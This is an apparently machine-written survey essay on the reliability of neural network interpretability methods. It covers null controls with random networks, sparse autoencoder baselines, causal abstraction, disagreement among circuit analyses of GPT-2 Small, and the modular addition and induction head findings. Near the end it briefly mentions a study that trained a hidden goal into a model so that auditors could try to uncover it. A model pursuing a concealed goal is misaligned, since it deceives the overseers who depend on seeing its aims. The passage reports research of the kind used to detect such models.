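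Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has a similar problem. An early example is the *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that the maps could still look plausible. A map that mostly traces objects' outlines will look sensible whether or not the network has learned to recognise them.

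For their own demonstration, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. A probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because an untrained network contains information about its input, whereas the dead brain contained none about the photographs. Even with random weights, "awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations, and a probe can learn the difference. The probe's result is therefore real, but it can't show that BERT learned to represent sentiment during training.

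### What a random network can rule out

The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is a null control. Researchers apply the same method to B copies of the network with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

They tried this control with probes and 20 random networks. Probes for sentiment beat guessing in every layer of trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random networks in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, another language model, probes for the coordinates of places did significantly better in the final layers.

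With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one random network does as well as the trained one, p rises to 0.095 and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that BERT does not represent sentiment. A p of 0.048 would also not be significant after a standard correction for testing a dozen layers, and the salmon study showed why such corrections are needed. Running more random networks would solve both problems.

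Méloux and colleagues call this control a very low bar. It can show that a result depends on training, but not that the network uses the information or that only one explanation fits. They see this last problem, identifiability, as the deeper one.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomized versions of those models. A language model then described each sampled feature based on text that activated it. The description's score measured how well a language model could use it to tell which highlighted words really activated the feature.

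In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, though in the smallest models the trained versions scored higher. Scores were near chance only in another control, which gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. So an autoencoder can find features that are easy to describe as long as the same word always enters the network in the same way.

Features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as we would expect from more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that the features reflect learned computation, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

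*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, supports this more limited conclusion. On Pythia-1B, autoencoders from the trained model did much better than those from a random one on most tests, including one of how well a few features can identify a concept. The trained model's autoencoders did only slightly better on automatic descriptions, and they did worse on a test of whether removing selected features harms a probe for one concept but not probes for others. These comparisons are not entirely fair, because ordinary probes also do worse on random networks.

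### Do trained features beat simple baselines?

A different control keeps the trained language model but randomizes part of the autoencoder. The *encoder* decides when each feature is active, and the *decoder* contains the direction that each feature adds when rebuilding the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a looser version, they let the decoder's directions change but kept them close to their random starting points. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The two columns come from different autoencoder designs, and higher values are better.

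| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Decoder kept near random values | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder recovers. Causal editing tests whether changing features can, for example, make the model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French.

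Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The table supports this for the looser baseline, but not for the two with fixed parts. The looser baseline could also have learned a lot, even though it is described as "near random". The *cosine* between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the start, compared with only about 0.02 typically for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

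Another result is more worrying. At one setting, the best single feature for a concept such as sentiment identified it with 0.70 accuracy, whether the decoder was trained or completely random. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

The other result comes from artificial data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated lists of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 out of 3,200 features, some of which were far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each recovered about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true features. The best found 43%, mostly the common ones. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the right features. However, when all the features were equally common, the best design found 99.9% of them. Real activations may also be organised differently from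 the artificial data.

MIB, a benchmark from 2025, tested methods for finding where a network represents a known variable. Autoencoder features did no better than raw neurons, while DAS did best. DAS has the advantage of being trained to find a specified variable, whereas people use autoencoders partly to find concepts that nobody has specified. Korznikov and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks, but they present their own results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general.

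These controls have the same purpose as the random reward in reinforcement learning. A score for trained features means little until we know how random features would score. But a random reward carries no information about the right answers, whereas features from a random network or decoder still carry information about the text, and some may be real but trivial.

### Mapping any network to any algorithm

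The most general form of the problem concerns *causal abstraction*, a precise definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then intervene on both the network and the algorithm and check whether the results agree. The share of cases that agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with a simple map. An algorithm checks whether two inputs are equal, does the same for another pair, and then compares the two results. In a small network that implements it, two hidden neurons compute

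h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If the inputs are equal, the neurons h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the neurons are 2 and 0. The map sets the algorithm's variable to "equal" exactly when h₁ = h₂. The network has already done most of the computation, and the map only compares the two neurons.

A more complicated map could run the algorithm itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any map is allowed, every network implements every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently powerful map can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm, and set new activations that lead to the desired output.

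They also showed this in experiments, where language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John when the map was powerful enough. Very small trained models that can't do the task also reached 100%. Sutter and colleagues note that this problem does not arise if the map has to be linear, which most research in this area already assumes. However, there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. The researchers found no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. The map needed for a perfect score did become simpler as training progressed.

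Philosophers know a version of this objection from debates about whether a brain, or even a rock, computes something. With enough freedom in how physical states map to computational ones, almost any physical system seems to implement any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that a theory of computation has to restrict the maps, and argue that the best approach is through generalization and prediction. A map that only memorized its training cases will fail on new ones, but one that runs the whole algorithm itself could generalize perfectly. Researchers therefore still need to limit the map's complexity or compare it with a map fitted to a random network.

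Unrestricted causal abstraction has the same weakness as the measures of compression, whose results depended on how researchers divided activations into bins. In both cases, the choice of measure can decide the answer. Researchers could still compare networks by agreeing on a fixed set of bins, but an unrestricted map gives every network a perfect score, so the scores can't distinguish between them.

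## How far does a discovered circuit depend on the analyst's choices?

Most circuit research doesn't use maps powerful enough to run a whole algorithm by themselves. But analysts still choose the prompts, the ablation method, the score and how many connections to keep, and different choices might lead to a different circuit. The effects are easiest to see in the most studied circuit in a language model, the one behind the sentences about Mary and John.

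### How GPT-2 Small finds Mary

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The paper called this task *indirect object identification* because the right answer, Mary, is the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

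GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads* that copy information from some tokens to others. The team worked backwards from the output, patching one path at a time, and found 26 heads that are mostly responsible for the model's answer. *Duplicate token heads* detect that John appears twice. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) pass this on, so later heads attend less to John. *Name mover heads* then attend mostly to Mary and copy that name to the output. The team tested the copying directly and found that when a name mover head attended to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

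Two smaller groups provide a second way to detect the repetition, and a third works against the right answer for reasons the team could only guess at. The last group, eight *backup name mover heads*, was a surprise. When the team ablated all the name mover heads at once, the model's margin (the score of the right name minus that of the wrong one) fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over their role.

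Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. For faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activity from similar sentences that mention three unrelated names. The circuit alone had an average margin of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, or 87%. (Unlike the faithfulness formula of Arora and colleagues, this one doesn't subtract the margin with everything ablated.)

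Their version of completeness removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and compares the margins F that remain:

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

If a model has two parallel circuits for the same job and a researcher finds only one, that circuit can still be perfectly faithful, even though the full model would keep working without it. "Interpretability in the Wild" tested for such omissions by removing the same set of heads from its circuit and from the full model, then measuring the gap between their performance. The gap was small for randomly chosen sets and for whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst possible set found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

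For minimality, removing each head should make a difference, at least when some others have already been removed. All 26 heads passed, although removing some of them changed the margin by only about 1% of its original value. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that work against the answer, was about as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness could not show which was the better account.

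The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. This supports the role of repetition, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

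### The same circuit with other scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller and colleagues tested this circuit differently. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads and specified the sentence positions where each head matters.

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
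| Write in values from another sentence instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the specified positions | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

A score above 100% means the circuit favours Mary more strongly than the full model does. Some combinations gave scores below zero, which means the circuit favoured John. The test in the first row is arguably the fairest, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections and positions. Miller and colleagues find that test's result concerning.

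The last row follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages gives a faithfulness of 100%. Calculating the ratio for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Scores for single prompts sometimes reached tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that such extremes usually come from how researchers define the score, not from defects in the circuit. That is plausible, since a margin of 1 in the circuit and 0.01 in the full model gives a score of 10,000%. But even the scores for the middle half of prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model much better on average than on individual prompts.

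Some of the disagreement between ablations is legitimate, because they measure different things. Every sentence in this task calls for a name, and the parts of the model that signal this need to be in the circuit only if the test replaces activations with zeros.

Miller and colleagues showed the same thing in a tiny transformer built directly from a known program, where the right circuit isn't in doubt. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automatic methods failed to recover this circuit fully. One connection they counted as part of it carries only token positions. Replacing its values with zeros removes that information, but replacing them with values from another input doesn't, because the positions are the same for every input. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the right circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

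### One task, 15,840 analyses

Miller and colleagues looked at a few choices at a time. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, combined seven choices, again for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their general logic. A circuit would be poor documentation if a second competent analyst would have found an incompatible one.

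Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and took every option from a published implementation. The last column of the table shows how often two analyses disagreed even when they shared a given choice.

| Choice | Options | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Score for judging circuits | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective for ranking connections | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
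| Source of altered sentences | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Only five of the seven ablations use altered sentences, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of those two choices. Multiplying by the other options gives 15,840 *specifications*, or complete sets of choices, excluding those with a seventh objective, which crashed every time. For 8,279 specifications, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement about which layers it mainly occupies (early, middle or late) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed).

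The *flip rate* is the probability that two specifications, picked at random, give different statements. If n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of specifications behind each statement, and N is the total, then

flip rate = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)]

If six of ten specifications give "early" and four give "late", the flip rate, or the share of specification pairs that disagree, is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%. In Mahale's study it was 73.2%, and the maximum with nine different statements is about 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%.

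The circuits also had little in common. In the median pair, only 4% of the connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in both. This overlap exceeded 80% in only 1% of pairs.

Much of this comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. A circuit with 10 connections can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of it. About 18% of pairs combine these two sizes. The statements also depend on size. In Mahale's counts, 84% of the distributed circuits were mainly in early layers and 74% of the sparse ones in late layers. Some of the contradictions may therefore be between a large circuit and a small part of it.

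Mahale controlled for this by comparing only circuits of the same size and checking only which layers they mainly occupy. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the plan's 20% limit. For random circuits of the same size, it was 38.2%. The discovered circuits therefore contain information about the model, though they agree with each other only moderately more often than random ones do.

The 27.1% figure is also hard to interpret because it combines very different groups. For the fuller statements, which gave almost the same average, the flip rate was 45% among the 2,492 circuits with 10 connections and zero among the 2,067 with 10,000. Neither rate means much. Accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits did little better than guessing between two names, and there is no reason to expect agreement about where they do the task. The largest circuits agreed, but so did random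 circuits of that size, because circuits that large have connections to every component. The circuits with 100 to 2,000 connections are more informative, and their flip rates were between 43% and 58%.

From these results Mahale derives an acceptance rule. Evidence counts at tolerance α only if

share of the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

At a tolerance of 0.2, at least 80% of specifications would have to give the same statement, but only 41.1% did. Mahale also tried five other kinds of statement, some more detailed and some less, and none passed. The closest, at 72.9%, was a statement with only two versions, meant for people affected by a system's decision.

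The rule spares a regulator from deciding which analyst made the right choices. But it tests whether analyses agree, not whether they are correct. Random circuits with 10,000 connections would pass at any tolerance, as would a statement too vague to be wrong. The result also depends on which specifications are counted. Mahale discarded 0.3% of specifications with one of the four scores and 77.9% with another, so the first score supplied 52% of the final statements instead of the planned 25%. The flip rate was still 59.4% when specifications shared a score, so this imbalance can't explain most of the disagreement, but it does affect the exact figures.

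The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m, with the criteria for success fixed in advance, but had not run it by August 2026.

### When more data would not help

Analysts may disagree because they have too little data or because the data can't settle the question. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary with the sample by drawing 100 random resamples of a data set and using each to search for a circuit. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits overlapped by 56% on average. They differed partly because a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt, and the fast approximations that most researchers use add further noise. More data and better approximations should reduce this kind of disagreement.

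Changing the settings had larger effects. In a version of Llama with a billion weights, one setting produced an indirect object circuit that overlapped only 7% with the most typical one. However, the circuits for this task had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they provide little evidence of how much good circuits would vary.

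The second cause is a lack of identifiability. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its parameters θ always lead to different distributions of observations:

θ ≠ θ′ implies P(observations | θ) ≠ P(observations | θ′)

The network with two weights from the discussion of flat minima fails this condition, and no amount of output data would help.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuit explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every subnetwork by itself, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. Each perfect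 circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. The team searched for neurons that, under intervention, behaved like the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms. It found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

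As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. But when the team trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks and also perform far more tasks, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger. Requiring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation either, and a difference of one neuron would be a weak reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

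Similar evidence comes from GPT-2 Small itself. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for indirect object identification, then searched for another, with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each circuit produced the right name every time with everything else set to zero.

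Two circuits that share few connections are not necessarily independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Perhaps the few shared connections are essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. In the second case, the search would have found a circuit that can do the task but may not normally do it. Makelov and colleagues raised a similar worry about directions that gradient descent finds.

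### One computation or many?

A defender of circuits could reply that different circuits are equivalent descriptions of one computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this reply in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, and has to answer D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies.

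In the largest model, circuits for words of the same frequency overlapped by only 39% when they were found from fresh samples. The average overlap of 37% between circuits for different frequencies is therefore weak evidence that the model uses separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Connections found only in one frequency's circuit also helped with the other frequencies, 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

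The team also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. Using the same tests, they then found different circuits that behaved differently.

But the circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rare words scored 92% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 72% on rare ones. The team attributes the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. The team used one discovery method with fixed settings for all the main comparisons, whereas Mahale varied the method.

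For indirect object identification, the evidence for equivalence is weaker. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer test between versions of a task. A circuit found on one version often failed on another, and for indirect object identification this happened in both directions in all three models. If the circuits were equivalent descriptions of one computation, they should have worked on each other's prompts.

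Mahale answers the reply with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two circuits succeed and fail on exactly the same prompts and 0 if they agree only as often as their accuracies would produce by chance. It was 0.015 over all pairs and below 0.05 at every size, so the circuits are not interchangeable in every detail. But if two circuits are each right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of prompts, and a low kappa only shows that their rare errors fall on different prompts. They could still perform the task in the same way. A better test would be to exchange activity between Mahale's most accurate circuits of similar size and check whether they still work.

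Whether an explanation needs to be unique also depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that most people accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an analyst who only wants to predict which sentences will confuse GPT-2 Small can use any circuit that predicts them correctly. To switch a behaviour off, however, the analyst has to find every circuit that could produce it. An analyst who knew only about the name mover heads could have removed all of them, and the model would still have answered "Mary".

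## Which interpretability findings have held up, and is the field better placed than training theory?

Analysts still disagree about what belongs in the GPT-2 Small circuit for names, but two other findings have held up better. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a website that grades published claims, gives its top grade to the explanation of how small transformers do modular addition, though only for those small models. It places induction heads, which copy repeated text, one grade lower, and the GPT-2 circuit below both.

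### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a "clock" with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. From its weights they worked out that it turns each number a into an angle wa and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called a frequency. The network then combines the two inputs with the identities

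cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which is highest when c is the right answer.

On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 has cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and the number 3 has cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, while 2 scores 0.87 and 7 scores −1.

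With 113 hours and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998, which are too close to tell apart reliably. The trained network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

The team checked the weights and activations against this algorithm.

| Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The weights from neurons to answers consist of sines and cosines at five frequencies | What was left over came to less than 0.55% of the weights' size |
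| Those weights pick out cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) from the neurons | These functions explained 93% to 98% of the variation |
| The answer scores are sums of cos(w(a + b − c)) | Such sums explained 95% of the variation |
| The network needs these directions | Without them, the loss was worse than for uniform guessing |
| The network needs no other frequencies | Removing the rest lowered the loss by 70% |

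They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change.

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study how the network learned. The network memorised its examples early but could not answer new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose sharply. This delayed jump is called *grokking*. They measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies and found that the circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400.

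### Clocks, pizzas and shuffles

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), similar networks did modular addition in another way. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it could not vary with the input, the network took the average of the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock again. This "pizza" method fails for opposite hours such as 1 and 7, because their average is the centre of the clock and has no direction. Its scores therefore have an extra factor:

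|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When the researchers kept one circle at a time, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores. The original "clock" formula explained about 75%, even though the network wasn't using that method. Without another formula for comparison, 75% could have seemed like decent support for the clock explanation.

Many networks used neither method. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of one-layer models and 6% to 12% of deeper ones arranged the numbers in clean circles. These figures depend on a strict definition of a circle and include many networks with weakened attention. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies, so perhaps most studies use settings that favour it.

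*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single, more abstract method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, the neurons for each frequency narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports this view by showing that the pizza's internal layout is a flattened version of a shape found in other networks.

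An account this abstract covers more networks but gives less detail about each. It did lead to a testable prediction that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the clock's size, and this held for clocks, pizzas and simpler networks.

Explanations of a related task conflicted more directly. A network has to combine two shuffles of five objects into one shuffle with the same effect, rather than add numbers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), networks do such tasks by representing each shuffle as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same set-up but concluded that the network sorts shuffles into sets, such as all those that move the third object to first place, and counts how many sets a candidate answer shares with the right one.

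In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier papers had missed. The networks did contain the matrices, but the matrices acted by rearranging a small set of learned vectors. To test this explanation, the team turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. The program ran three times as fast as trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, while the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, the new explanation may be incomplete or the calculation too cautious.

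### Induction heads

If a text contains "Professor Okafor" and "Professor" appears again later, an induction head makes "Okafor" a more likely next word. First, an attention head in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it, so "Okafor" carries the information that it followed "Professor". At the second "Professor", the induction head attends to "Okafor" because it followed an earlier "Professor", and copies it to the output.

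Several kinds of evidence support this account. According to the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, researchers decoded the algorithm from the weights of some heads, then found heads that behaved the same way in models with up to 13 billion weights. They tested the larger models on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the models could not rely on grammar or memorised text. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), blocking only the heads' characteristic attention pattern hurt performance about as much as removing the heads.

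Some heads do this kind of copying, but they also do other things. Participants in the dialogue estimated that code for strict induction would recover only about 10 to 20% of what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. Some of the rest may come from variants, such as matching a longer phrase.

The broader claim that induction heads drive *in-context learning* has not held up as well. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. But most people use the term to mean *few-shot learning*, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt.

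Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function vector heads* in 12 models. Function vector heads are heads whose average activity on a task can help a model do that task even when the examples in the prompt have the wrong answers. The two groups hardly overlap, but heads that score highly as one type tend to score fairly highly as the other. Removing the top induction heads can therefore remove some function vector heads too.

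In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still hurt it badly. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in the larger models, though the gap shrank as the models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three more models.

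Induction heads may still help models acquire few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt saw some heads start as induction heads during training and later become function vector heads, but never the reverse. Removing heads from a finished model can't show whether that early stage was necessary.

### What the successful explanations had in common

Both explanations made exact predictions that researchers could check without first labeling a feature. The trigonometric account predicts what the weights contain, and the induction account predicts where a head attends in random text. The rule for starting weights, one of the few explanations of training that have held up, was just as specific. By contrast, the main evidence that ROME edited stored facts was that the edits worked, and the main evidence for many autoencoder features is a plausible description.

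The evidence was also more varied. It included weights, activations, interventions and changes during training, so one faulty tool was less likely to produce the whole result. Mechanistic Validity adds that most circuit studies show a behaviour needs certain parts, but not that those parts are enough to produce it. It names modular addition and induction heads as the exceptions.

But these were also easy cases. Modular addition has a known right answer for every input, and copying random tokens is almost as well defined. We can't tell from them how often the same methods would succeed on something like deception. In both cases, the original observation held up better than the generalization. Some networks do use the clock method, though others add differently, and some heads do copy, though other heads matter more for few-shot learning.

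### Is a trained network easier to explain than training?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers know every weight, can observe every activation exactly, and can change any part of the network and repeat the experiment perfectly. By contrast, testing an explanation of a training trick often requires training new networks.

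Exact interventions can also expose faulty tools. Many circuit searches save time by estimating the effect of a patch from the gradient instead of measuring it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared estimated and measured effects in five small transformers that track nested brackets. The correlation ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, far below the pass mark of 0.99 that McCann had set in advance. In a Pythia model it was 0.05. Each comparison covered ten components or fewer, so the figures are rough, but estimates this inaccurate are a poor guide to a circuit.

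Researchers can also build models whose mechanism they already know. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check whether a method recovers the program. But trained networks may be organised differently, so a method that works on a constructed model could still fail on a trained one. McCann's hand-written design for the bracket task needed 3 attention heads and 15 neurons, while the trained network used all 8 heads to some extent and all 256 neurons in each layer.

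Researchers can also train a known behaviour into an ordinary model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a study in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to find it without being told what it was. This is closer to the real problem, but the researchers who trained the model know only its goal, not how the network represents or pursues it.

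Despite these advantages, interpretability researchers have to choose among far more possible explanations than training theorists do, because a circuit can be any subset of a model's connections. A hypothesis about warmup usually concerns one or two quantities that apply to the whole network.

Labels can also mislead. Researchers describe a neuron that is active on French text as a "French neuron", but as one participant in the dialogue observes, it might do something different that happens to matter only in French. Mechanistic Validity makes a similar objection to the label "world model" for a board position that a probe can read from a game-playing network. The label suggests that the network uses the position to reason about the game, which a probe can't show.

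Redundant components, such as GPT-2 Small's backup heads, make interventions harder to interpret. Results also may not transfer directly between networks. McCann trained an autoencoder on one Pythia model and applied it to another that differed only in its random seed. The autoencoder reconstructed the second model's activations worse than predicting their average would have, until McCann rotated those activations to match the first model's.

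Finally, interpretability often lacks an outside measure that would force researchers to correct a mistake. A training trick has to improve speed or accuracy, but autoencoder researchers could keep improving reconstruction without learning whether the features were useful. Google DeepMind says its team made this mistake in 2024. The team had expected probes built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but its tests showed this was mostly false.

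This last difference is smaller than it seems, because accuracy shows whether a trick works, not whether its explanation is right. Batch normalization kept improving networks for three years while people repeated the wrong explanation of why it worked. Interpretability researchers have better tools for testing a specific claim about a specific network, but they don't always use them right away. They could have compared fact tracing with fact editing from the start, but the comparison came a year after ROME. Extending a claim to other networks is hard in both fields.

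### Full explanations, useful ones, or neither

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six orientations in interpretability research. The sharpest disagreement is between "ambitious" researchers, who want to understand networks completely, and "pragmatic" ones, who want enough understanding to solve a particular problem. Others doubt that either goal justifies much investment in studying mechanisms.

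In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for explaining models fully. Gao compares studying a model's outputs to debugging software with occasional print statements, and fully understanding the model to using a debugger, which quickly reveals wrong assumptions. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning as models change.

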